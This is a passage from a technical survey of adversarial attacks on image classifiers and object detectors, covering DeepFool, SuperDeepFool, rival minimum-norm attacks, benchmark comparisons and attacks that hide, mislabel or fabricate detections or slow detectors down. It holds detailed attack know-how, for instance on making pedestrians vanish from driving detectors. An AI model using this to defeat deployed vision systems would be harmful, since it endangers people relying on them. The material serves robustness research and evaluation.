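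Shortening also shows how much each fault costs. The table gives ℓ2 perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10 for DeepFool and for SuperDeepFool, the successor that the same researchers designed:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool, shortened to the boundary | SuperDeepFool, shortened to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained, R1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
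| Adversarially trained, R2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, R3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

On the ordinary network, overshoot accounts for 0.03 of the 0.10 difference between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. The other 0.07 arises because DeepFool reaches the boundary at a more distant point. On R3, overshoot accounts for 0.23 of the 0.32 difference.

### SuperDeepFool's extra projection

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x̃. It then computes w, the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score at x̃. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. With x₀ for the original image, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

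x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), DeepFool reaches the boundary at (1, 1), and w is (0, 2). The dot product of (1, 1) and w is 2 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the new point is 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1). The length of the perturbation falls from 1.41 to 1. If the boundary is a straight line, (0, 1) is the closest point on it to the original image.

When the boundary is curved, the projection usually lands slightly to one side of it. If the projected image still has its original label, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from that point and projects again. It stops when a projected image has a new label, which took no more than about six rounds in these tests. A final search along the perturbation can remove any overshoot.

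Each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to w, so too many projections in a row can pull the image back into its original class. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several schedules on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone had a median perturbation of 0.15 and used 14 gradient computations per image. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection reduced the median to 0.13, and following each step with three projections gave 0.14. The schedule with the smallest median, 0.10, ran DeepFool until the label changed before each single projection and used 32 gradient computations per image.

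They proved that repeated projection alone either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks it to nothing. They have no proof that the full alternation converges, and on a strongly curved boundary it may not. In the earlier DeepFool example, with the score x² + 4y² − 4 and the starting point (3, 2), successive rounds alternate between two parts of the ellipse, both about 2.1 from the starting point, while the nearest boundary point is 1.96 away. The method therefore depends on boundaries being fairly flat near real images, and earlier studies of deep networks had found that they are.

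### Five rival approaches

The Carlini–Wagner attack (2017) minimises a single sum, which *TabAttackBench* (2025) writes as ‖x − x′‖ + c·z(x′), where z measures how far the image is from being misclassified. If z falls by 1 for each unit the image moves towards the boundary, moving lowers the sum only when c is above 1. The image then moves to the boundary, whereas with c below 1 it stays where it is. The right c differs from image to image, so the attack runs many times with different values, which makes it very slow. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) recounts that the attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities.

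DDN ("decoupled direction and norm", 2019) has no such weight. It uses the gradient only for direction and sets the length of the perturbation separately. DDN reduces the allowed length by a small percentage if the current image fools the network, and increases it otherwise. The image therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction of the perturbation improves.

FAB ("fast adaptive boundary", 2020) is the method most similar to DeepFool. It also approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves the image onto it, but it keeps pixel values within their valid range and pulls each step back towards the original image.

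FMN ("fast minimum-norm", 2021) extends DDN's idea to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and to ℓ0, the number of changed values. If a perturbation fools the model, FMN shrinks the allowed size towards that of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it increases the allowed size.

Like Carlini–Wagner, ALMA (2021) uses a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weight during a single run. The weight rises while the image keeps its original label and falls once the label has changed. The name refers to the augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

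### What SuperDeepFool gains

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all of these attacks. The table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation, followed by the average number of gradient computations per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26, 14 | 0.31, 23 | 1.36, 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12, 90,000 | 0.21, 82,667 | 1.17, 52,000 |
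| DDN | 0.13, 100 | 0.17, 1,000 | 1.10, 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 900 | 0.81, 900 |
| FMN | 0.11, 100 | 0.10, 1,000 | 0.82, 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10, 100 | 0.10, 100 | 0.85, 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09, 25 | 0.09, 37 | 0.80, 49 |

SuperDeepFool cuts DeepFool's perturbation by about two thirds on ordinary networks and computes less than twice as many gradients. The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain because the SuperDeepFool paper reports DeepFool's perturbation on an ordinary Wide ResNet as 0.19 instead of 0.26 in its test of shortening perturbations. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is therefore between twofold and threefold.

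SuperDeepFool's advantage over its best rivals is mostly speed. Its perturbations are only 0.01 shorter than ALMA's on the ordinary networks, but on CIFAR-10 it took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.71 seconds for ALMA and over 12 minutes for Carlini–Wagner. On an MNIST network trained for certified robustness, ALMA found shorter perturbations, with a median of 1.26 compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 5.31 for DeepFool, but it needed 1,000 gradients while SuperDeepFool needed 52.

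An inaccurate attack can distort comparisons between networks. In the max-pooling test described earlier, DeepFool's median distance was 0.90 with pooling and 0.40 without, so pooling appeared to more than double robustness. SuperDeepFool's median distances for the same two networks differed by only about 30%.

### AutoAttack and a faster variant

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy at a fixed budget with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. Users don't choose the step size, so they can't repeat the step-size mistake that made AARD look robust. One version maximises the ordinary classification loss. The other targets particular wrong classes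 with a loss that stays the same if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant, which is a simple way to mask gradients. The remaining two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack changes random square regions of the image and uses no gradients.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced targeted APGD, the slowest component of AutoAttack, with SuperDeepFool and called the result AutoAttack++. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack++ needed 23% to 65% fewer gradient computations than AutoAttack. It found more adversarial examples on four networks and the same number on one. On the remaining network, labelled R4 in that test, it found fewer, leaving robust accuracy at 68.4% compared with 67.6% for AutoAttack.

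On two networks, AutoAttack++ lowered robust accuracy by about four points more than AutoAttack did. This is surprising, because in a separate check on 1,000 images, SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD succeeded on almost the same images. A safer variant runs SuperDeepFool before all four original attacks. It should succeed on every image where AutoAttack does, and it was still up to twice as fast because the slower attacks had fewer images left to process.

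### Training on SuperDeepFool's examples

The same researchers trained a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes and then on SuperDeepFool examples for 60 more. It classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.0% for a published network trained on DDN examples. Four of five minimum-norm attacks found median distances of 1.01 to 1.06 on the new network and 0.71 to 0.75 on the DDN-trained one. The fifth, FMN, found 1.43 on both.

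AutoAttack gave a more mixed result. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 83.1% for the new network and 78.1% for the other. At 0.5, the figures were 68.1% and 67.5%, a difference of six images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the gap was larger, at 38.1% against 29.6%.

Other networks have scored higher than these. One in the AutoAttack++ comparison kept 82.3% at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and Scionis and colleagues measured 67.8% at the ℓ∞ budget for the two strongest of their CIFAR-10 networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues wanted to find out which attack produces the best training examples when everything else stays simple, rather than to set a record. Their evidence that SuperDeepFool beats PGD for training is indirect, because they compared their network with a DDN-trained one. They chose that network because earlier work had found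 it more robust than a PGD-trained one.

### Which attacks lead now

Researchers who propose an attack also choose the networks, settings and code for rival attacks in the comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this freedom by running 102 implementations of some 20 attacks with the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each implementation by its *optimality*, where 100% means that, on every image, it matched the shortest perturbation that any tested attack found.

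An attack can score well below 100% on optimality even when its perturbations are only slightly too long. Suppose the shortest known perturbations for three images have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds perturbations of lengths 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Optimality compares how far the two average lengths fall below the largest of the shortest known lengths, which is 3. The shortest known perturbations average 2, which is 1 below, and the attack's average 2.33, which is 0.67 below. The attack scores 0.67/1, or 67%, although its average length is only 17% above the best.

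These are the ℓ2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks for one implementation of each attack:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarially trained with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
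| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

DeepFool was among the five worst performers. On four of the five networks it stopped after fewer than 100 forward passes, so a lack of computing budget was not the main reason. It nearly always changed the label, but with perturbations that were far too long. DeepFool and FAB both fail on the network with masked gradients, probably because they calculate the length of a step from the size of the gradient. DDN and APGD use only the gradient's direction. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all top-ranked attacks use a similar method to keep the step size independent of the gradient's size, and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

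The choice of implementation can affect an attack's score as much as the choice of attack. In the ℓ1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets.

*AttackBench* ranks DDN first among ℓ2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the SuperDeepFool comparison places it behind ALMA, FAB and FMN on both datasets. Different iteration limits and networks may explain the disagreement. Neither *AttackBench* nor the July 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues tested SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its lead over the other attacks comes from its designers' own tests.

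Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination of attacks instead of the best single one. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly spends more passes on whichever attack improves the combined result most per pass. They also added APGD_min, a version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs in order to find the smallest perturbation. The table sets the winners in *AttackBench* beside the way the 2026 procedure divided a budget of 12,000 passes:

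| Norm | Best single attack, 2024 | Share of passes in the 2026 combination |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero 71%, PDPGD 27%, FMN 3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (CIFAR-10), APGD (ImageNet) | APGD_min 75%, PDPGD 23%, FMN 3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | PDGD 51%, ALMA 25%, APGD_min 24% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | APGD_min 63%, PDPGD 29%, FMN 8% |

PDGD and PDPGD update the perturbation and the weight on misclassification together, much as ALMA does. DDN was available for the ℓ2 combination but received no passes. It may still be a strong attack, because the procedure also leaves out strong attacks when the others already find the same perturbations. ALMA performed poorly on average in *AttackBench* but was excellent on some networks, so it still contributes to a combination.

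The number of changed values has no useful gradient, since each value adds 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it changes by any amount. *σ-zero* (2024), the ℓ0 winner, replaces this count with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where δᵢ is the change to value i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so gradient descent can push small changes to zero.

Scionis and colleagues held back 13 networks for testing. At the budgets normally reported with AutoAttack, the new ℓ2 combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. The ℓ1 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. In ℓ∞, the most common setting, the new combination did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also used fewer passes, at most about 7,000 on these networks. It remains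 the better choice for a standard ℓ∞ test, and its gradient-free component offers some protection against masked gradients, which the 2026 combinations do not.

### One perturbation for many images, and other offshoots

DeepFool also became a component of attacks with other goals. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by the DeepFool researchers and a colleague, describes a single pattern v that changes the label of most images it is added to. The procedure starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever v doesn't change an image's label, DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that would, and the procedure adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, a projection shrinks it back. After several passes, v changes the labels of the chosen share of the training images.

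A universal perturbation has to be much larger than one made for a single image. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), universal perturbations limited to 4% of the image norm fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more. That limit is about 15 to 20 times the average size of DeepFool's perturbations on ImageNet. But an attacker computes the pattern only once and needs no gradients for new images. About 2,000 training images are enough to compute a pattern that fools an ImageNet network half the time, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that the patterns often work on other networks too.

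*SparseFool* (2018) changes as few pixels as possible. It uses DeepFool to find a boundary point, treats the boundary there as flat, then changes the most influential pixels first, each as far as its valid range allows. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient difference was (3, 4) and the score gap was 3, so the ℓ1 step changed only the second pixel, by 0.75. If that pixel can change by at most 0.5, the score gap shrinks from 3 to 1, and the first pixel has to change by 0.33 to close the rest.

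According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool took 7 seconds per image on ImageNet and changed 0.21% of the pixels on average, which is about 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Changing the same number of random pixels fooled the networks far less often. On CIFAR-10, an older attack that searches for a single decisive pixel found sparser perturbations than SparseFool. Sparse perturbations can still be visible, because each pixel can change a lot, and the noise becomes noticeable as more pixels change.

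The original DeepFool cannot target a particular wrong label. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted version that steps towards the chosen class each time instead of the nearest one. This makes the perturbation larger. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues adapted SuperDeepFool in the same way, its median perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.22, and it failed on 1.8% of images.

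Recent variants adapt DeepFool to data other than photographs. *MiniFool* (2025), written for particle physics, scales the changes to the input by the measurement uncertainty, because DeepFool can otherwise produce physically impossible values such as negative pixels. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) attacks a detector of false signals in vehicle networks with a version of DeepFool that limits and rescales the gradients. This version succeeded 99% of the time and needed smaller changes than the original.

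## How are gradient attacks adapted to detectors?

DeepFool changes a classifier's answer by pushing the image across the nearest decision boundary. A detector has no single boundary, because it makes thousands of decisions about the same image. YOLOv3, a one-stage detector that attack researchers often target, outputs 10,647 candidate boxes, three for every cell of a 13-by-13, a 26-by-26 and a 52-by-52 grid (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*). It discards low-confidence candidates before non-maximum suppression (NMS). To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to push every candidate around them below the confidence cut-off, because NMS keeps the next best candidate if only the best one drops out.

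The gradients of the detector's loss terms can point in different directions. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) has no useful gradient, since it sorts and deletes boxes by fixed rules. Attackers therefore usually leave it out of the gradient computation and target the candidate boxes before NMS filters them.

### One object, three boxes

Suppose three candidate boxes cover a pedestrian. DeepFool's formula gives a linearised distance to rejection for each one, namely the amount by which its score exceeds the cut-off, divided by the length of the score's gradient. Let these distances be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The original DeepFool would step to the nearest boundary, 0.2 away, which removes the third box and leaves the pedestrian detected. Hiding the pedestrian takes the shortest perturbation r that meets three conditions at once:

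uᵢ · r ≥ dᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3

where dᵢ is the distance for box i and uᵢ is the direction, of length 1, in which its score falls fastest.

The answer depends on the angles between these directions. If all three point the same way, a perturbation of length 0.5 removes all the boxes, because a step long enough to reject the most distant box also rejects the others. If they are perpendicular, moving along one direction doesn't affect the other boxes, so the perturbation needs components of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and its length is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04) = √0.54 ≈ 0.73. Directions that partly oppose each other require a longer perturbation. If the first two are 120 degrees apart, those two boxes alone require a length of 1.0, and if they are exactly opposite, no perturbation removes both boxes in the linear approximation.

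If the directions are perpendicular, the required perturbation grows with the square root of the number of boxes, so 50 boxes, each at a distance of 0.5, would require a perturbation of about 3.5. Fabrication needs only one candidate above the cut-off, so the perturbation it requires depends only on the smallest distance.

DeepFool has seen little published use against detectors. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) includes it in a study of transfer to detectors, but is a weak example because it computes the perturbations on ImageNet classifiers. It therefore tests only whether a classifier's adversarial examples carry over. The computation required may be one reason for DeepFool's limited use. A true detector version would need a separate gradient for every candidate at every step, while a single backward pass gives the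 gradient of a sum over all candidates.

### DAG: one sum over many classifications

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first gradient attacks on detectors, uses such a sum. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, start from the observation that Faster R-CNN classifies each proposed region separately. DAG tries to make all these classifications wrong:

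1. For each image, pick a random wrong label for every class, so that all "dog" proposals might have to become "train".
2. Find the active proposals, meaning those that the network still classifies correctly.
3. For each active proposal, take the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the gradient of the right label's score, and add up the results.
4. Rescale the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, add it to the image and go back to step 2.

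DAG stops when no active proposals are left or after 150 iterations, and it does not limit the size of the perturbation. Each term in the sum is the same kind of gradient difference that DeepFool uses, but DAG chooses the rival class at random and does not calculate a distance.

Dropping the finished proposals keeps the perturbation short. In the earlier example of three boxes with perpendicular directions, DAG with very small steps lowers all three scores until the third box crosses its boundary at 0.2. It then lowers only the other two until they cross theirs at 0.5. The total perturbation is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which has a length of 0.73 and is the shortest that crosses all three boundaries. An attack that kept pushing all three equally would end at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.87.

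This attack can partly fail because the perturbation also changes which regions the detector proposes. Xie and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN might still classify the new proposals correctly, so they attacked many more regions than the detector normally uses. They raised the overlap at which NMS deletes a proposal from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. They kept those that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a confidence above 0.1 for its class. A new proposal then usually lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. Denser sets of proposals reduced the detector's accuracy further.

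On PASCAL VOC, DAG cut the mAP of the strongest Faster R-CNN model tested from 72.1 to 3.4. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, mAP was 72.0, so the damage comes from the pattern, and noise of the same strength does almost no harm.

They also argue that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, which label every pixel, because an image contains far more possible boxes than pixels. Their measurements offer little support for this. The attack took an average of 47 and 41 rounds on two detectors and 32 and 54 on two segmentation networks, and the perturbations were smaller on average for the detectors.

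The detector perturbations were tiny. Their reported sizes correspond to a typical change of 0.2 to 0.4 brightness levels per colour value, about the same as DeepFool needed to change one label on GoogLeNet. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the boxes around an object are closer to the parallel case than to the perpendicular one. That would make sense, since neighbouring boxes mostly use the same backbone features.

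### TOG: a false list of objects

DAG needs a set of proposals to relabel. TOG ("targeted adversarial objectness gradient") works on any detector that has a training loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, replace the true list of objects in that loss with a false list O* and then change the image so that the loss falls:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, O*)) )

This is PGD with the sign of the gradient step reversed, and it moves the image towards one for which the false list would be correct. The choice of list determines the type of error.

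For a vanishing attack, the list is empty. The class and box terms count only candidates assigned to an object, so both drop out. What remains, up to a constant weight, is the penalty for seeing objects in background:

L = −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this sum and one with 0.1 adds only 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the candidates that still look like objects, much as DAG concentrates on its active proposals.

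For a mislabelling attack, the list contains the objects that the detector found in the clean image, with the same boxes but wrong labels. Chow and colleagues tried both the most likely wrong class and the least likely class as the new labels. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to a single object, describing attacks that delete or relabel one chosen object in the list.

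For fabrication, TOG uses the detector's clean detections as the list and reverses the sign, so the loss rises. Since nearly all candidates are background, raising the loss mostly means raising their objectness. A later description of the method, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses only the objectness term for both vanishing and fabrication.

Chow and colleagues also computed universal perturbations that make objects vanish. The table shows the mAP under each attack at ε = 8, with ten steps of size 2 for the attacks on individual images:

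| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely wrong label | Least likely label | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| SSD512, PASCAL VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

The mAP alone does not show whether an attack achieved its goal. Vanishing attacks lower it because the detector misses objects, and fabrication attacks lower it because false boxes outrank the true ones. A mislabelling attack that accidentally made every object vanish would appear highly successful if judged by mAP. For this reason, Winter and colleagues propose separate measures for localisation and classification errors.

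The universal pattern is weaker, especially against SSD512, but much faster to use. Computing it for a smaller version of YOLOv3 took 8 hours, and adding it to an image took 1.4 milliseconds. The vanishing attack needed 0.37 seconds for each new image, which is too slow for live video. Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because applying it requires no access to the detector, but computing it required the detector's gradients, so the results in the table are white-box.

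### Attacking one term of the loss

TOG's vanishing attack relies on objectness alone, and some detectors are far more vulnerable to attacks on objectness than to attacks on class or box predictions. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked YOLOv4's three loss terms separately on the KITTI street-scene dataset. Ten-step PGD at ε = 8 lowered the clean mAP of 80.1 by 9.6 points through the class term, 10.7 through the box term and 55.8 through the objectness term.

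Attacking all three terms together lowered mAP by 55.5 points, slightly less than attacking objectness alone. The difference was larger with FGSM, where the full loss lowered mAP by 22.0 points and objectness alone by 27.3, apparently because the class and box terms turn FGSM's single step in a less damaging direction. Choi and Tian also plotted the adversarial examples for one street scene on a two-dimensional map. Examples from the class and box terms formed separate groups, and those from the objectness term overlapped both. Such maps can distort distances, so the mAP figures are better evidence that the gradients conflict.

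Li and colleagues found something quite different on COCO. They attacked three undefended detectors at ε = 4, half the usual budget, with 20 steps of size 1. One of the three, DN-DETR, is a transformer detector that trains faster than the original DETR. These are the AP50 scores:

| Detector | Clean | Attack on class term | Attack on box term | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
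| FCOS (one-stage, no anchors) | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Here the class term was enough to make all three detectors fail, although Choi and Tian's class attack had lowered YOLOv4's score by less than 10 points at twice the budget. The number and size of the steps differed, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Choi and Tian's objectness attack succeeded with the same steps as their class attack.

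A more likely explanation is that "class term" means different things in different detectors. YOLOv4 has a separate objectness score, and its class term covers only the boxes assigned to an object. In the other three detectors, the class scores also determine whether the output contains an object, so attacking them can make objects vanish or appear. Li and colleagues' breakdown of the errors is consistent with this explanation. The class attack mainly caused missed objects and detections in empty background, and it seldom made the detectors confuse one class with another.

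The near-zero scores also mean that more specialised white-box attacks can do little further damage to undefended models. AFOG, a 2025 attack on transformer detectors, learns which image regions to concentrate on, but ordinary PGD already lowers DN-DETR's score to 0.2.

### Turning NMS against the detector

NMS is based on the assumptions that boxes with a large overlap show the same object and that the one with the highest score is the best. An attacker can exploit either assumption by changing the boxes that go into NMS, without needing a gradient through NMS itself.

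Daedalus breaks the first assumption by shrinking the boxes so that they overlap less. Suppose two candidate boxes of equal size have centres 16 pixels apart horizontally. If each box is 100 pixels wide, their IoU is 84/116 = 0.72, and NMS with a typical threshold of 0.45 deletes one of them. If each is 20 pixels wide, their IoU is 4/36 = 0.11, and NMS keeps both.

Wang and colleagues designed three loss functions for this. All of them push the confidence of each box in the attacked classes towards 1, so that the box passes the first filter. The most direct one then minimises the IoU between every pair of boxes, but 10,647 boxes can form almost 57 million pairs. A second shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart. The cheapest only shrinks them, by minimising the average over boxes of

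(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Like the Carlini–Wagner attack on classifiers, Daedalus adds this loss to the size of the perturbation and searches for the best weighting of the two. It is therefore a minimum-norm attack, whereas TOG keeps the perturbation within a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues report that 99.9% of the resulting detections were false and that mAP fell to 0.

ShiftAttack exploits the assumption that the highest-scoring box is the best one. According to Winter and colleagues, it raises the confidence of badly placed boxes so that they replace well-placed ones. Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes for a pedestrian. Box A has a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.85 with the pedestrian, and box B has a score of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.45. The boxes overlap enough that NMS keeps only the higher-scoring one, normally A. If the attacker raises B's score to 0.95, NMS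 keeps B and deletes A. Under AP50, B then counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed, although the network had placed a good box around them.

The same mechanism can hinder a vanishing attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that an attack that only lowers scores mainly suppresses the well-placed boxes. A looser box with a moderate score may then survive NMS, so the detector still reports the object. Reducing only the overlap also fails, because the IoU falls to around 0.6 while the confidence stays high enough for a detection. The paper's attack therefore lowers both confidence and IoU.

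### Slowing the detector down

A YOLO network performs the same number of calculations for every image of a given size. The running time of NMS, however, depends on how many candidate boxes pass the confidence filter. If NMS deletes none of them, it compares the first box with all the others, the second with all those after it, and so on, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

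*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) builds a universal perturbation that exploits this. The attack's loss has three parts. The first raises the confidence of rejected candidates only up to the cut-off of 0.25, so that once a false box has passed the filter, the attack moves on to others. The second shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus, so that NMS deletes fewer of them in each round. The third favours keeping the original detections in place, so that operators take longer to notice the attack. PGD then minimises the weighted sum under an ℓ2 budget.

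The tests used a laptop graphics card and YOLOv5, with "car" as the class of the false objects. The results on images from a driving dataset show a conflict between the aims:

| | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack that preserves detections | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Attack that ignores them | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

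The attack that ignored the original objects also had a larger perturbation budget, 70 instead of 30. On video clips from a car, it raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. The version that kept 77% of the objects increased the total time by only 45%. The attack with the largest slowdown therefore also makes the detector miss most real objects. Both versions leave false cars in the output, where anyone who looks can see them.

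The measured times rise much more slowly than the number of comparisons, probably because a graphics card makes many comparisons at once. The threat therefore depends on the hardware. *Overload* (2023) notes that NMS takes a negligible share of the time on high-end graphics cards but a critical share on edge devices, the small computers that run a detector inside a camera or vehicle.

A system could cap the processing time or the number of candidates. Shapira and colleagues object that a time cap would interrupt detection, which is what the attacker wants, and that a cap on candidates may discard real objects. The second objection is weaker against their own attack, which raises the scores of false boxes only to the cut-off. A system that kept the few hundred highest-scoring candidates would therefore retain most of the confident real detections. An attacker who knew about the cap could raise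 the false boxes' scores further, and the attack would then be closer to an ordinary fabrication attack than to a delay.

### One pattern for a whole video

A fixed surveillance camera films a background that hardly changes. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (October 2025), Jacob, Shao and Kasneci used this to compute a single perturbation for all frames of a clip. They attacked Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The attack increases the error in the outlines and lowers the confidence of the boxes, averaged over the frames.

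To make the perturbation less visible, the attack penalises its *nuclear norm* instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Any pattern of pixel changes is a sum of simple layers, each made up of multiples of a single row. The nuclear norm is the sum of these layers' strengths. Penalising it drives most of the strengths to zero, which leaves a few regular stripes, mainly in the background. By contrast, an attack with an ℓ1 penalty produced flickering noise that trailed behind moving objects.

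Under the new attack, the detector returned 6% as many boxes as on the clean video for PETS2009, surveillance footage of people walking, and 19% as many for webcam footage of a street crossing in Michigan. Under the best rival methods, it returned 63% and 34% as many, respectively. When the new attack used only the strongest layer, the figures were 45% and 42%, so the weaker layers contribute a good deal.

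These percentages are not comparable with the COCO scores, because they are based on the number of boxes, whether or not the boxes are correct, and because the attack has no budget ε. Jacob and colleagues also optimise the pattern on the same clip that it attacks, whereas an attacker of a live camera would need a pattern that works on later footage. Their method assumes a stationary camera, which suits surveillance better than driving. The attacker must also be able to alter the video between the camera and the detector, since the pattern covers the whole frame and exists only as changes to pixel values.

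## Do attacks work on detectors the attacker cannot inspect?

DAG, TOG and PGD all need the detector's gradients, which an attacker rarely has for a system that someone else runs. Without them, the attacker has to query the detector repeatedly or use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on a *surrogate* (a detector of their own) and applies it to the target. Transferred perturbations reduce some detectors' accuracy to near zero and barely affect others. Much of the difference seems to depend on how similar the surrogate's backbone is to the target's.

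### Queries and surrogates

In principle, an attacker can estimate the input gradient from queries instead of computing it by backpropagation. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, submits the image and notes how much the "person" score changes, which gives one entry of the gradient. The whole gradient for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels would take over a million queries, so practical attacks change many pixels at once or run a guided random search. The Evaporate Attack (2020), which hides objects from the detector, combines a genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation, according to Winter and colleagues. Query attacks still typically need hundreds or thousands of queries, which an operator could notice or block.

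A pure transfer attack needs no queries, but the perturbation tends to fit the surrogate's peculiarities. Two common remedies are momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, added both to TOG and ran it for 200 steps on YOLOv3 with ε = 5. The attack reduced mAP from 52.1 to 0.4 on YOLOv3, but only from 62.2 to 37.6 on Faster R-CNN.

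### Helper objects and balanced surrogates

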